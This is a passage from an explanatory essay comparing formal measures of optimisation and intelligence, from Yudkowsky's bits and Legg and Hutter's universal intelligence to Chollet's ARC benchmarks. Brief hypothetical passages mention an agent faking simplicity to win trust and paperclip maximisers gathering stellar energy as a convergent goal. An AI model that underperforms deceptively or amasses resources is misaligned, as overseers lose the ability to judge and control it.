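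The code assigns each outcome a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. For utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the weights are 1, 8 and 16, the probabilities are 0.04, 0.32 and 0.64, and the descriptions are 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits long. Moving from the worst outcome to the middle one saves exactly 3 bits, which is the difference in utility. If all the utilities doubled, the saving would be 6 bits. The equivalence is sound, and it lets us read a utility function as a model of the world an agent is trying to bring about. But as a measure of optimisation, it only relabels units of utility as bits.

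### Six conditions and what they leave

Later in 2023, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote down what they wanted from a measure that compares an action with the default.

1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score alone.
3. So does adding the same number to every utility.
4. An action with the same expected utility as the default scores zero.
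5. An action with a higher expected utility scores higher.
6. If a weighted coin decides between two actions, the score is the weighted average of their separate scores.

They added an informal seventh condition, that the measure be interesting and not weird. It should lead to insights that are hard to get from utilities directly, as Shannon's information does for probabilities, and it should not depend on outcomes that never happen.

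Yudkowsky's measure meets the second, third and sixth conditions. It fails the fourth and fifth, as the gamble shows. It also fails the first, because if the middle outcome's utility rises gradually from 3 to 4, the best outcome stays at 1.58 bits until the two utilities are equal, then drops abruptly to 0.58.

A measure that meets all six turns out to be expected utility again. By the coin condition, the score of an action must be an average of fixed scores for its possible outcomes. Since a higher expected utility always means a higher score, these outcome scores rank every possible gamble just as the utilities do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that two sets of numbers can agree on every gamble only if one is the other multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. The outcome scores are therefore utilities on a new scale, and the fourth condition fixes the shift:

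OP = (expected utility of the action − expected utility of the default) ÷ scale

(One case needs to be set aside. For an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, the conditions contradict one another, because shrinking every utility to zero would have to both preserve the score and erase it.)

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel took this as moderately strong evidence that no measure can meet all seven conditions, but left open whether a clever choice of scale would produce something new. One reader had already suggested dividing by the standard deviation of utility under the default, which puts the sure thing 0.39 standard deviations above doing nothing. Medical researchers report the effects of treatments in much the same way. This would be a sensible way to compare two systems with the same goal, even if it adds no information about optimisation beyond what is already in the utilities.

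The conditions are also open to question. Suppose a man wants as much income as possible, and an ordinary job would pay more than an armed robbery. Getting away with the robbery is surely harder, but the fifth condition requires the job to score higher. The conditions concern how well an action satisfies the agent's preferences, whereas Yudkowsky's bits were meant to measure how hard the outcome was to achieve.

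Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, suggested dropping the coin condition. His measure starts from disturbance, which is how far an action moves the probabilities of outcomes away from the default, regardless of anyone's preferences. If an action raises expected utility, its score is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved an equally high expected utility. If it lowers expected utility, its score is minus the smallest disturbance needed to get back to a result as good as the default.

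Garrabrant measures disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. For a default p and an alternative q, it is the sum of p × log₂(p/q) over the outcomes. In the example, the smallest disturbance that gives an expected utility of 3 changes the three probabilities from one third each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Its divergence is (1 + 0 − 0.58)/3, or 0.14 bits. Forcing the middle outcome every time is a much greater disturbance, but it gets the same score of 0.14 bits.

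| | Sure thing | Default | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 3 | 2.33 | 2 |
| Yudkowsky's bits | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Gain in expected utility ÷ range of utilities | 0.17 | 0 | −0.08 |
| Garrabrant's bits | 0.14 | 0 | −0.02 |

Garrabrant's measure ranks the actions correctly and still uses bits, but an action's score is no longer an average over its outcomes, so individual outcomes don't have their own scores. The measure also gives an infinite score to an action that guarantees the best outcome, because this form of the divergence is infinite whenever the alternative distribution rules out an outcome that was possible by default. Swapping the two distributions in the formula would give that action 1.58 bits, the same score as under Yudkowsky's measure.

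### Choosing what would have happened anyway

All these measures except Wentworth's need a default, and its source is not always clear. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a reply to one objection gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the room would be tidy without the robot only one time in 2,048, a tidy room scores 11 bits. If a housemate tidies up every other day, the same work by the robot scores 1 bit. One critic said that working out the default was basically the whole problem, because it requires knowing how hard things are to bring about in a given place, such as finding a taco in a desert rather than in Berkeley.

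A second complaint was that someone who has read the robot's program expects a tidy room, so the robot would seem to optimise less the better people understood it. Yudkowsky's definition avoids this because it measures how surprising the tidy room would be without the robot. A person can be certain that the robot works and still calculate 11 bits. Critics still objected that the number depended on somebody's beliefs about what would have happened without the robot. The reply was that an experiment could replace those beliefs. One could prepare the room the same way twice and record what happens with the robot and then without it.

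That works for small scores. At 11 bits, an experimenter would have to watch about 2,000 rooms without a robot to expect a single tidy one. Ruth's 40 bits would require about a trillion guessers. Large scores therefore nearly always come from calculating what chance would do, and are only as reliable as that calculation.

A high score is also weaker evidence of an optimiser than it looks, because the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the outcome is with an optimiser compared with how likely it is without one. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that if any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that there isn't one, even though chance would produce an outcome that good only once in 1,024 times.

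Imagining the world without the optimiser can also be hard. A visitor who works out the chance of reaching the airport has to picture the friend turning at random while the roads, the car and the traffic stay the same. The visitor can't use their actual beliefs, because those include the friend's wish to get there. Someone has to decide which part of the world is the agent before removing it, and a general procedure for this would probably need a way to detect agents first. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to use optimisation power to discover agents in an unfamiliar system, such as a cell or the inside of a neural network, but it matters much less for a robot with an off switch.

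### Rare is not the same as hard

Another of Yudkowsky's readers compared two tasks, the easier of which scores more bits. Both require a string of ten million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may be the same. A few lines of code can do this, but only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the string has to be an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Writing a good song is much harder, but success scores fewer bits because far more strings qualify.

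Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy because people see the pattern without noticing any effort. The alternating string would be harder to find for a mind that could only submit strings and be told "pass" or "fail". He concluded that what humans find impressive is more complicated than optimisation power, and depends partly on how easy it is to find a program that solves the problem.

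One reply was that even if the tester instead graded each string on a scale from bad to good, the digit task would still be much easier than the song. If the tester reports how many neighbouring pairs differ, a simple program can repair the string from one end to the other in about ten million attempts. If the grades keep leading the search to false peaks, finding an equally rare target might take longer than the age of the universe. Yudkowsky accepted in his later essay that "some search spaces are just easier to search than others", though he did not think easiness could be defined without naming a particular way of searching. That seems right, but it means the number of bits doesn't measure how much skill the task required. Pressing a button that brings about the best possible world scores vastly more than pressing one that dispenses a taco, though both take the same skill.

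### Amoebas and flatworms

A more recent proposal builds the cost of searching into the measure. Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (2025), treat biological intelligence as efficiency in solving problems, and want a number that applies to cells and tissues as well as to animals with brains. Their search efficiency is

K = log₁₀(cost of a blind search ÷ cost of the organism's search)

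A K of 0 means the organism does no better than chance, and each additional point means it uses a tenth of the resources. K also fixes the problem with Yudkowsky's division. If each guess takes one operation, the base-2 version of K is roughly the bits achieved minus the base-2 logarithm of the operations used. The mind that achieved 40 bits with a trillion operations then scores about 0, and the one that achieved 80 bits with two trillion scores about 39.

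Their simpler case is the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which crawls towards food by following a chemical gradient. A cell wandering at random would need 15,000 to 20,000 seconds to cover 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length. Chis-Ciure and Levin put the actual time at about 100 seconds, which makes the amoeba 150 to 200 times as efficient as chance and gives a K of 2.18 to 2.30. A different textbook formula for random movement would halve that advantage. The 100-second figure also looks optimistic, since these amoebae usually crawl at about 10 micrometres a minute. At that speed, the amoeba would be 25 to 33 times as efficient as chance.

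In the other case, barium chloride destroys the heads of *Dugesia* flatworms, but worms kept in it have grown new heads that tolerate the chemical by day 37. About 2,700 gene transcripts differ in activity between the new heads and normal ones. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires the right change in just ten of these, which allows 5.6 × 10²⁷ combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take 1.9 × 10²⁰ years. The worm is about 10²¹ times faster, so K is about 21.

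Chis-Ciure and Levin call this a conservative estimate, and they warn that K is only as good as the model of blind search behind it. Here the result depends almost entirely on that model. If five genes had to change instead of ten, K would be about 9, and with twenty genes it would be about 44. If a billion different combinations worked equally well, K would fall by about 9. Nobody has measured any of these numbers. The amoeba's K of 2 is based on a random walk whose speed biologists have observed, so it is not really comparable with the worm's 21.

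The worm also may not search through combinations of genes at all. It may have inherited a general response to disrupted cells that happens to work against barium. In that case evolution did most of the searching, and the 37 days are mainly the time it takes to grow a head.

### Who earned the bits

The same uncertainty affects every score of this kind. Ruth gets 40 bits for full marks on her multiple-choice test, but so would a classmate who memorised the answer key without understanding integrals, or one who copied from her. Measuring search efficiency, which takes resources into account, makes the problem worse. The classmate with the key finishes in a minute and Ruth takes an hour, so he scores higher than she does.

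One could count the time he spent memorising, but then Ruth's years of lessons should count too, and it is hard to say where to stop. Yudkowsky noticed the same problem in the case of Deep Blue. Its programmers did their work once, while the machine had to search afresh in every game. Whether a win reflects the machine's ability or theirs depends on where one starts counting the work, but the number of bits is the same either way.

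It is just as hard to tell from the total whether someone planned. The friend who reaches the airport may have planned the whole route, followed a satellite navigation system or driven the same roads every day for ten years. To tell these apart, the visitor would need to change the conditions, for example by closing a bridge and switching off the navigation. A driver who can plan will still get to the airport, but one who knows only a single route probably won't. The visitor could record the result in bits, but noting who arrived would work just as well.

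## Universal intelligence: average success across computable environments

Optimisation power scores one outcome at a time, so a chess program and a person who copes with almost any situation may get the same number of bits. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a score that also reflected breadth. They compared psychologists' definitions and noticed that most involve an individual, a goal, and surroundings the individual does not fully know in advance. From this, they informally defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then turned that definition into a formula.

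### The formula

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is how well the agent does in that environment, and 2^(−K(μ)) is how much the environment counts.

An *agent* is anything that chooses each action based on what has happened so far. An *environment* is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a *reward*, a number for how good the agent's situation is. In Legg and Hutter's example, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, the best guess is one. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, two is the right answer 81 per cent of the time, and a player who keeps count will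 soon switch to guessing two.

The environment includes everything except the choice of actions, so the agent's body is part of it. This answers Kralisch's objection about the woman who loses her legs. In the formula she is the same agent in a different environment, so her score stays the same.

V is the total reward the agent can expect. This is hard to define because which agent has earned more can depend on when the rewards are counted. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it trails by 900 to 936. Legg and Hutter did not want their definition to depend on a cut-off or a discount rate, so they admit only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. The balance between early and late rewards is then part of each environment, and V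 always lies between 0 and 1.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. An environment's weight halves with each extra bit of its *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(μ), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the *reference machine*. This machine must be universal, meaning it can run any program that any other computer can run. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop, whereas a typical random string of that length has no description much shorter than itself.

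The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. More than one explanation fits whatever an agent has observed, just as more than one rule fits the numbers 1, 2, 4. Legg and Hutter wanted agents that prefer the simplest explanation to do better on average, even if they are sometimes unlucky. In their example, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and hands over the next one each time the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, yes is clearly the sensible answer, but saying it then gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Averaging reduces the effect of such luck, because a game with a trap at the thirteenth note takes a longer program than the same game without one, and so gets less weight in the average.

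### Two agents and two environments

Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 2 and 5 bits and weights of 1/4 and 1/32. Agent A scores 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one, while agent B scores 0.1 and 0.9.

- A: 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/32 = 0.23
- B: 0.1 × 1/4 + 0.9 × 1/32 = 0.05

A's universal intelligence is more than four times B's, although their unweighted averages are identical. On a different reference machine, the first environment might take 5 bits to describe and the second only 2. Without any change in either agent, their totals would then swap, making B the more intelligent one.

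Even with the reference machine fixed, simple environments matter far more than complex ones. Deep Blue therefore scores badly. Chess takes many bits to describe, so perfect play adds almost nothing to the total, and Deep Blue is useless at everything else. Legg and Hutter argue that a very basic program that records the reward following each action and usually repeats the best action would score higher. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost completely on the others. This may be a little overstated, since there are so many complex environments that their tiny weights can add up, though any single one hardly matters.

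### Success by any method

The formula has no term for how an agent chooses its actions. Legg and Hutter illustrate planning with a playground slide. In round k, an agent at the bottom can rest for a reward of 2^(−k−4) or climb for no reward. If it climbs, it slides down in the next round whatever it does, and a slide in round k earns 2^(−k). An agent that looks only one round ahead always rests, and collects 1/16 in total. An agent that looks two rounds ahead climbs whenever it can, and collects 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, or 1/3.

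However, an agent that always outputs "climb" also gets 1/3, without any foresight. A tester would need a second environment, such as a ladder that leads nowhere, to distinguish it from the planner. The formula includes that environment and many others, so the agent that always climbs gets a lower total than the planner, as do many agents that rely on similar tricks.

Under this definition, a sufficiently large table of stored responses could count as intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for human in typed conversation by looking up every reply. Legg and Hutter answer that they "simply do not care" whether a high-scoring agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, because they are interested in the range of problems it can solve. They also hold that understanding matters only if it changes performance.

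AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000, gets the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a possible explanation of what it has seen, gives simpler explanations more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that a program can come as close to AIXI's score as one likes just by memorising what AIXI would do in the first k rounds, if k is large enough.

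The score also mixes capability with learning capacity. Rewards count from the first round, so an agent scores higher if it knows what to do at the start or learns it quickly. Legg and Hutter write that dealing with a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, and that intelligence is adapting as fast as the problem allows. But their formula gives the same credit for a reward whether the agent learned how to earn it or always knew. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that AIXI is a learning algorithm. It is therefore fair to compare AIXI with a language model's design and training method, or to compare a trained model with an AIXI that has seen the same data.

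### A score nobody can compute

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. To show that a 50-bit program is the shortest one for an environment, someone would have to check that no shorter program works. Some shorter programs run for a very long time and others run forever, and no general method can tell which are which.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities. Nobody can look for every possible regularity, so in practice people run a limited set of statistical tests. If those tests defined randomness, a sequence designed to pass them would count as random however orderly it was. This defends the definition well but offers little help to someone who wants to compare two actual machines.

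Legg and Joel Veness approximated universal intelligence in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) by testing agents in environments generated from randomly sampled programs. An earlier related test, the C-test of 1998, asks people or machines to continue letter sequences. One of its easier items is a, d, g, j, which has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. A harder one is c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, which has a complexity of 14 and continues with d. The C-test replaces Kolmogorov complexity with Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Levin complexity is computable because a search can abandon any program once its running time pushes its total above that of a program already found. Legg and Hutter's main complaint about the C-test is that the test-taker only watches a sequence and never acts on anything.

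Legg and Hutter now use their own measure loosely. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report they wrote with Genewein and others, uses the score to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum reaching far above the human level, but describes this use as "not literal".

### Whose computer?

A 3-bit change in each complexity was enough to swap the ranking of agents A and B. Any universal machine can run another's programs through a translating program, so complexities on two machines can differ by at most the length of the translator. Legg and Hutter expected this length to be small for reasonable machines. But even a 100-bit translator would allow an environment's weight to change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰.

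This does limited harm when predicting a sequence. A predictor that starts with odd assumptions makes some extra mistakes but recovers, because it sees the right answer whatever it predicts. An agent may never recover, because it sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter construct weights that make AIXI expect zero reward forever if it departs from some chosen routine. As long as the routine yields tolerable reward, AIXI never tries anything else, so it never finds out that this expectation is wrong.

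Leike and Hutter also alter the measure itself by giving 99.9 per cent of the weight to a single environment, in which one first action leads to maximum reward forever and another leads to zero reward forever. An agent that happens to make the right first move scores above 0.999, and one that makes the wrong move scores below 0.001, whatever else either can do. A machine that requires a 10-bit prefix before every ordinary program produces weights like these, since 2⁻¹⁰ is about 0.001. With suitable weights, any computable strategy can score very close to the maximum, even doing nothing. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective", even though Hutter helped to invent it.

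*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions making AIXI explore more as a remedy for its side of the problem. More exploration helps an agent recover from bad assumptions, but the measure still needs a reference machine.

The obvious reply is to ban contrived machines, and Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, had already shown that the measure is biased without some such constraint. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One could require a short translator to and from a standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by favouring machines that others can simulate with short programs, but he proved that this procedure never reaches a stable answer. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness found that several small modifications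 to their reference machine left their results qualitatively unchanged, which is mildly encouraging, but they tested only variants of one machine.

If every environment counted equally, the measure could not distinguish between agents. Each environment that rewarded a behavior would have a counterpart that punished it, so all agents would get the same average score. Hibbard proves this kind of result, known as a no-free-lunch theorem, for a finite version of the measure. The measure must therefore give some environments more weight than others, and the dispute is over which weighting to adopt. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason for adopting Legg and Hutter's weighting.

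In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) accepts that the choice of reference machine is a human one and uses a language model. In his new C-test, the task is to continue lists such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", which names Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. An item's difficulty is the sum of two numbers. The first is the fewest bits needed to describe the pattern, where a description's length in bits is calculated from the probability the model gives it after reading the list. The second is the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens the model needs to work out the answer. If the description has a probability of 1/1,024 and the answer takes 256 tokens, the difficulty is 10 + 8 = 18 bits.

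Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve models. Harder items had lower success rates, with a rank correlation of −0.79, where −1 would mean that success fell at every step up in difficulty. A fairly small model (14 billion parameters) was enough to set the scale, and it can certify items that no current system can solve. But his approach gives up neutrality between cultures and species, one of the original attractions of universal intelligence. The test also still only requires models to continue sequences.

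### An agent that lives in its world

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent and environment exchange signals but are otherwise separate. Nothing in the environment can damage the agent, alter its memory or interrupt its thinking. AIXI needs infinite computation to choose an action, so on a real computer it would never act.

Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing resources out of the definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. That is fair, but real agents also have limited time to decide, as a rat does when a cat approaches.

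*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removed the separation between agent and environment in two steps. It first put the agent's code and memory inside the environment. In each round the agent proposes its next program, but the environment determines which program comes next and may alter the proposed one. The paper then had the environment do the agent's computing as well, so the agent's thinking takes time in the environment. An agent's value becomes the expected utility of its initial program, and only that program's length is limited.

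They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a block of cells containing a pattern they call its heart, and it gains utility for every step the heart survives. Small moving patterns called gliders may drift in and destroy the heart. The best starting block is the one whose heart is expected to last longest, which may require the agent to detect and avoid gliders.

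This picture is more realistic, but it makes the agent harder to identify. The heart may drift away from its original cells, and the line between agent and surroundings may disappear after the first few steps. Someone still has to decide which part of the world to score, as they do when imagining the world without an optimiser. Embedding also means that no agent can be best in every environment. Orseau and Ring note that for each agent there is an environment that reads its code and gives it nothing, while giving every other agent full reward.

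### Paperclips and staples

Legg and Hutter took the idea of reward from animal training, where treats can teach a dog almost any trick even though it cannot follow an explanation of what its trainer wants. But the score reflects skill only in agents that pursue the reward. Leike and Hutter describe a "twin sister" of AIXI that makes the same calculations and then takes the action with the lowest expected reward. Minimising reward perfectly is just as hard as maximising it, yet the twin gets the lowest score. The forum post *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* discusses whether utility functions could replace rewards, but a measure that used one fixed utility function would have the same problem with agents that pursued other goals.

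In 2025 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor compared a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible with one whose goal is to make staples. It would be wrong to call the first machine stupid for making few staples. But both machines would benefit from gathering energy, perhaps even from the stars, because energy is a *convergent instrumental goal*, something useful for almost any final aim. Taylor suggested, as a rough definition, that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve such goals. The words "tends to" allow for bad luck, as Legg and Hutter's average does.

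Taylor's measure puts the two machines on the same scale, but it doesn't fully separate intelligence from goals. She pointed out that a very impatient agent would neglect to build up energy and would score low, and an agent that wanted to die as soon as possible would score lower still. Either might reason well about how to get what it wants. Resources also count directly as success, so unless both agents start with the same amount, the comparison again favors the billionaire.

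One commenter objected that instrumental goals matter only in games with many turns, where gains from one turn help in the next. The commenter argued that intelligence should apply to any game, including those with a single move, so gathering resources is a consequence of intelligence in certain settings and can serve as a measure of it, but does not define it. Taylor conceded that answering a maths question might take only one turn, but thought longer games were generally more important because large achievements, such as inventing a technology, take many steps.

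Another commenter wanted to use information instead of energy. The proposed formula adds the number of bits an agent can predict of its next observation to the number of bits its actions determine in the outside world. It then subtracts the bits the agent fails to predict and a penalty for the size of its memory. Its advantages are that it applies to a single step and doesn't mention goals. But it counts how much an agent changes, regardless of whether the changes are of any use to the agent. A printer that fills page after page with random digits determines a huge number of bits, and nobody would call it intelligent.

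A third suggestion was to count how many different goals an agent could reach if given them. Taylor asked whether a paperclip maximiser could be said to reach a world with few paperclips. It could if its goal were a separate part that someone could swap without changing the rest, but a mouse's brain may have no such part.

### When looking less clever pays

Richard Ngo used a version of Legg and Hutter's definition that referred to cognitive tasks. A reader questioned the change because skill at tasks and success at goals seemed to be different things. A child who fills in a pattern test without caring about the result, for example, may be very clever but achieve little. Ngo answered that the two ideas were closer than they seemed, because Legg and Hutter build the goal into each environment through its reward. He had added "cognitive" to make clear that greater physical strength does not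 make an agent more intelligent.

The reader's deeper objection was that if intelligence means success, then by definition being more intelligent can never be a disadvantage overall. The reader would have preferred to leave that as an empirical question. Suppose a simple thinker chooses an action worth 10, a more sophisticated one notices an extra consideration and chooses an action worth −10, and one who thinks further still chooses an action worth 20. If every environment worked like this, the definition would rank the second thinker below the first, although the second thinks better. Ngo was willing to accept this because he thought a trait that made agents do worse across a wide range of environments could reasonably count as making them less intelligent.

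He found the reader's next example more persuasive. Someone who can prove that they are not very clever may be easier to trust. An employer worried about fraud might hire a bookkeeper who plainly could not falsify the accounts over one who could. The first bookkeeper gets the job and the reward, but it would be strange to call her the cleverer of the two for that reason. A third candidate, clever enough to fake being simple, would count as more intelligent on either definition. Averaging over many environments reduces the effect of such cases by an amount that depends on how common they are and how much weight they carry.

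Both agreed that it would be useful to define intelligence in terms of mental processes such as planning and abstraction. Ngo thought that defining it by behaviour had been a sensible start when many researchers were reluctant to discuss human-level AI. He now wanted a cognitive definition, even if it ranked every possible agent in the same order as the behavioural one, because it would give more insight into how such systems work. On the playground slide, for instance, it would distinguish the agent that looks two rounds ahead from the one that can only climb, without anyone having to build a second ladder.

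## Skill-acquisition efficiency and the ARC puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet wanted a measure that, unlike universal intelligence, would separate learning a skill from already having it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can raise it as much as they like, either by building in knowledge of the task, which he calls *priors*, or by supplying more training data.

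Chollet's extreme case is a program that stores the right response to every situation it has met and handles a new one by looking up the closest match. With enough data, it could reach almost any level of skill without being able to handle anything very different from what it has stored. A real example is OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019 after playing the equivalent of 45,000 years of games. Chollet points out that within days of getting access to it, players well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it.

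He therefore defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, or how much skill a system gains relative to its priors and experience. This is close to learning capacity, but he also gives a formula for it.

### The formula

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)]

The important part is GD ÷ (P + E). Each of the three terms is a fraction of the length, in bits, of the shortest program that can do the task to the required standard.

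- P, for priors, is the share of those bits that the system already contains before training.
- E, for experience, is the relevant information that training offers and the system still lacks, added up over every step of training.
- GD, for *generalisation difficulty*, is the share still missing from the initial system and the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. It is high when training leaves a lot to work out.

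The rest of the formula takes averages. C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. Only curricula that bring the system to the required level of skill, θ, count, so a system that never reaches θ scores zero on that task. ω reflects how valuable that level of skill is. The last step averages over a scope of tasks, which somebody has to choose. Chollet chooses tasks that matter to humans, since he doubts that anyone can measure intelligence without reference to some scope.

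### Ten examples or a thousand

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 100 bits long, and two systems each start with 20 of those bits. The first reaches the required standard after 10 examples, each of which gives it 5 new bits. It gets 50 bits from experience and must reach the other 30 by generalising, so its score is 0.3 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.43.

The second system reaches the same standard after 1,000 examples. It retains so little from each one that the next still offers it about 5 missing bits, which adds up to 5,000 bits, or an E of 50. Its score is 0.3 ÷ (0.2 + 50), or 0.006. An exam at the end would give the two systems the same mark, but by Chollet's formula the first is about 72 times as intelligent. (With 1,000 examples to fit, the shortest training solution would probably also be closer to the real one, which would lower GD and widen the gap.)

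The number of examples is only a rough guide to E. If 990 of the thousand had been copies of examples the system had already learned, they would have added nothing to E. A program with the whole solution built in scores zero, however well it performs, because it has nothing left to generalise.

The formula relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so, like universal intelligence, it is uncomputable and depends on the choice of reference machine. It also doesn't account for computation, so a system that spends a week processing ten examples gets the same score as one that spends a second. Chollet does mention that one could add time or energy to the formula.

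A less obvious problem is deciding when training starts. Suppose the developer of the second system then tests it on a related task. The 1,000 examples it has already been trained on are now part of the initial system, so they count as priors, and P cannot exceed 1 however wasteful that training was. The same problem arises whenever a large language model is tested on its ability to learn.

### Inside an ARC puzzle

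Chollet published the formula with a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell of the answer right.

In an invented example, the first grid contains two red shapes and a blue one on the right, and the grid paired with it contains only the blue one. The next pair starts with two green shapes and a yellow one on the right, and ends with only the yellow one. The rule could be "keep the shape with the odd colour" or "keep the shape on the right". A third pair, in which the kept shape is on the left, rules out position. The test grid might then have five shapes in colours the solver hasn't seen yet.

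An ARC score is the percentage of such puzzles a system solves. It measures skill but leaves out most of the formula. Chollet tried to hold the missing terms constant through the design of the puzzles. To control for priors, he restricted the puzzles to what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from early childhood. It includes counting, simple geometry, and the ideas that objects hold together and that some things pursue goals. But the score does not measure what else a system knows. To control for experience, he gave every solver the same few pairs, but nobody counts what a system trained on beforehand. He also wrote the hidden puzzles to differ from the public ones, but admitted that he could not quantify how much they differed.

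He also acknowledged that there were only 1,000 puzzles, that their ideas might overlap, and that nobody had shown that scores predicted anything outside the test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) expands on the last point, arguing that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The formula averages over a scope of tasks, and ARC samples only a small part of any scope that would interest most people.

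These gaps matter little when comparing two people, or a person and a simple program, but they matter a great deal for a model trained on much of the internet, possibly including the puzzles.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

For several years the first version remained very hard for AI systems. Researchers at New York University found that people solved about 64 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles on average, while GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's best models in mid-2024, solved about 5 per cent. In the 2024 contest, run by a foundation that Chollet co-founded, the record score rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent, according to ARC Prize (2024).

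In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on ARC, or 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o3 to reason at length before answering. It had also trained the tested version on three quarters of ARC's public training puzzles.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the format, but its puzzles combine several rules or make a rule depend on context. Each puzzle had been solved by at least two people within two attempts. The o3 model that OpenAI released the next month scored about 3 per cent. According to Adaline Labs' *ARC-AGI In 2026*, the top entry in the 2025 contest scored 24 per cent at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle (ARC Prize's figure), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 per cent at $2.20.

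*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) identifies the *refinement loop* as that year's main advance. In this loop, a system proposes a solution, checks it against the example pairs, and revises it until it fits. This optimisation runs separately for each puzzle, in addition to the training that produced the system.

A year later the benchmark was nearly solved. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85 per cent on the hidden puzzles in the 2026 contest and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 per cent. Entries have to run offline on limited hardware, so they could not use the largest commercial models. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87.22 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard with an openly available language model and four modest graphics chips. Several copies of the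 model wrote and tested small programs for each puzzle, and a further step inspected and revised their answers.

Cost varies much more than accuracy does. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC systems, found that some with similar scores differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. The cheapest approach may be the one in Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026). Their program searches for short programs that fit the examples, guided by hand-written detectors for things like objects, and uses no neural network. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each.

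ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots cost per puzzle against score as a measure of efficiency. This is useful to anyone paying to run the systems, but Chollet's formula defines efficiency differently and has no term for money or computation. If chips became ten times cheaper, every system would look more efficient on the chart without having become better at learning. Case and Danger's program is extremely cheap to run partly because its programmers supplied priors by hand, and the formula counts priors against a system.

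### ARC-AGI-3: learning a game

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. An agent sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to experiment. People can complete all the games.

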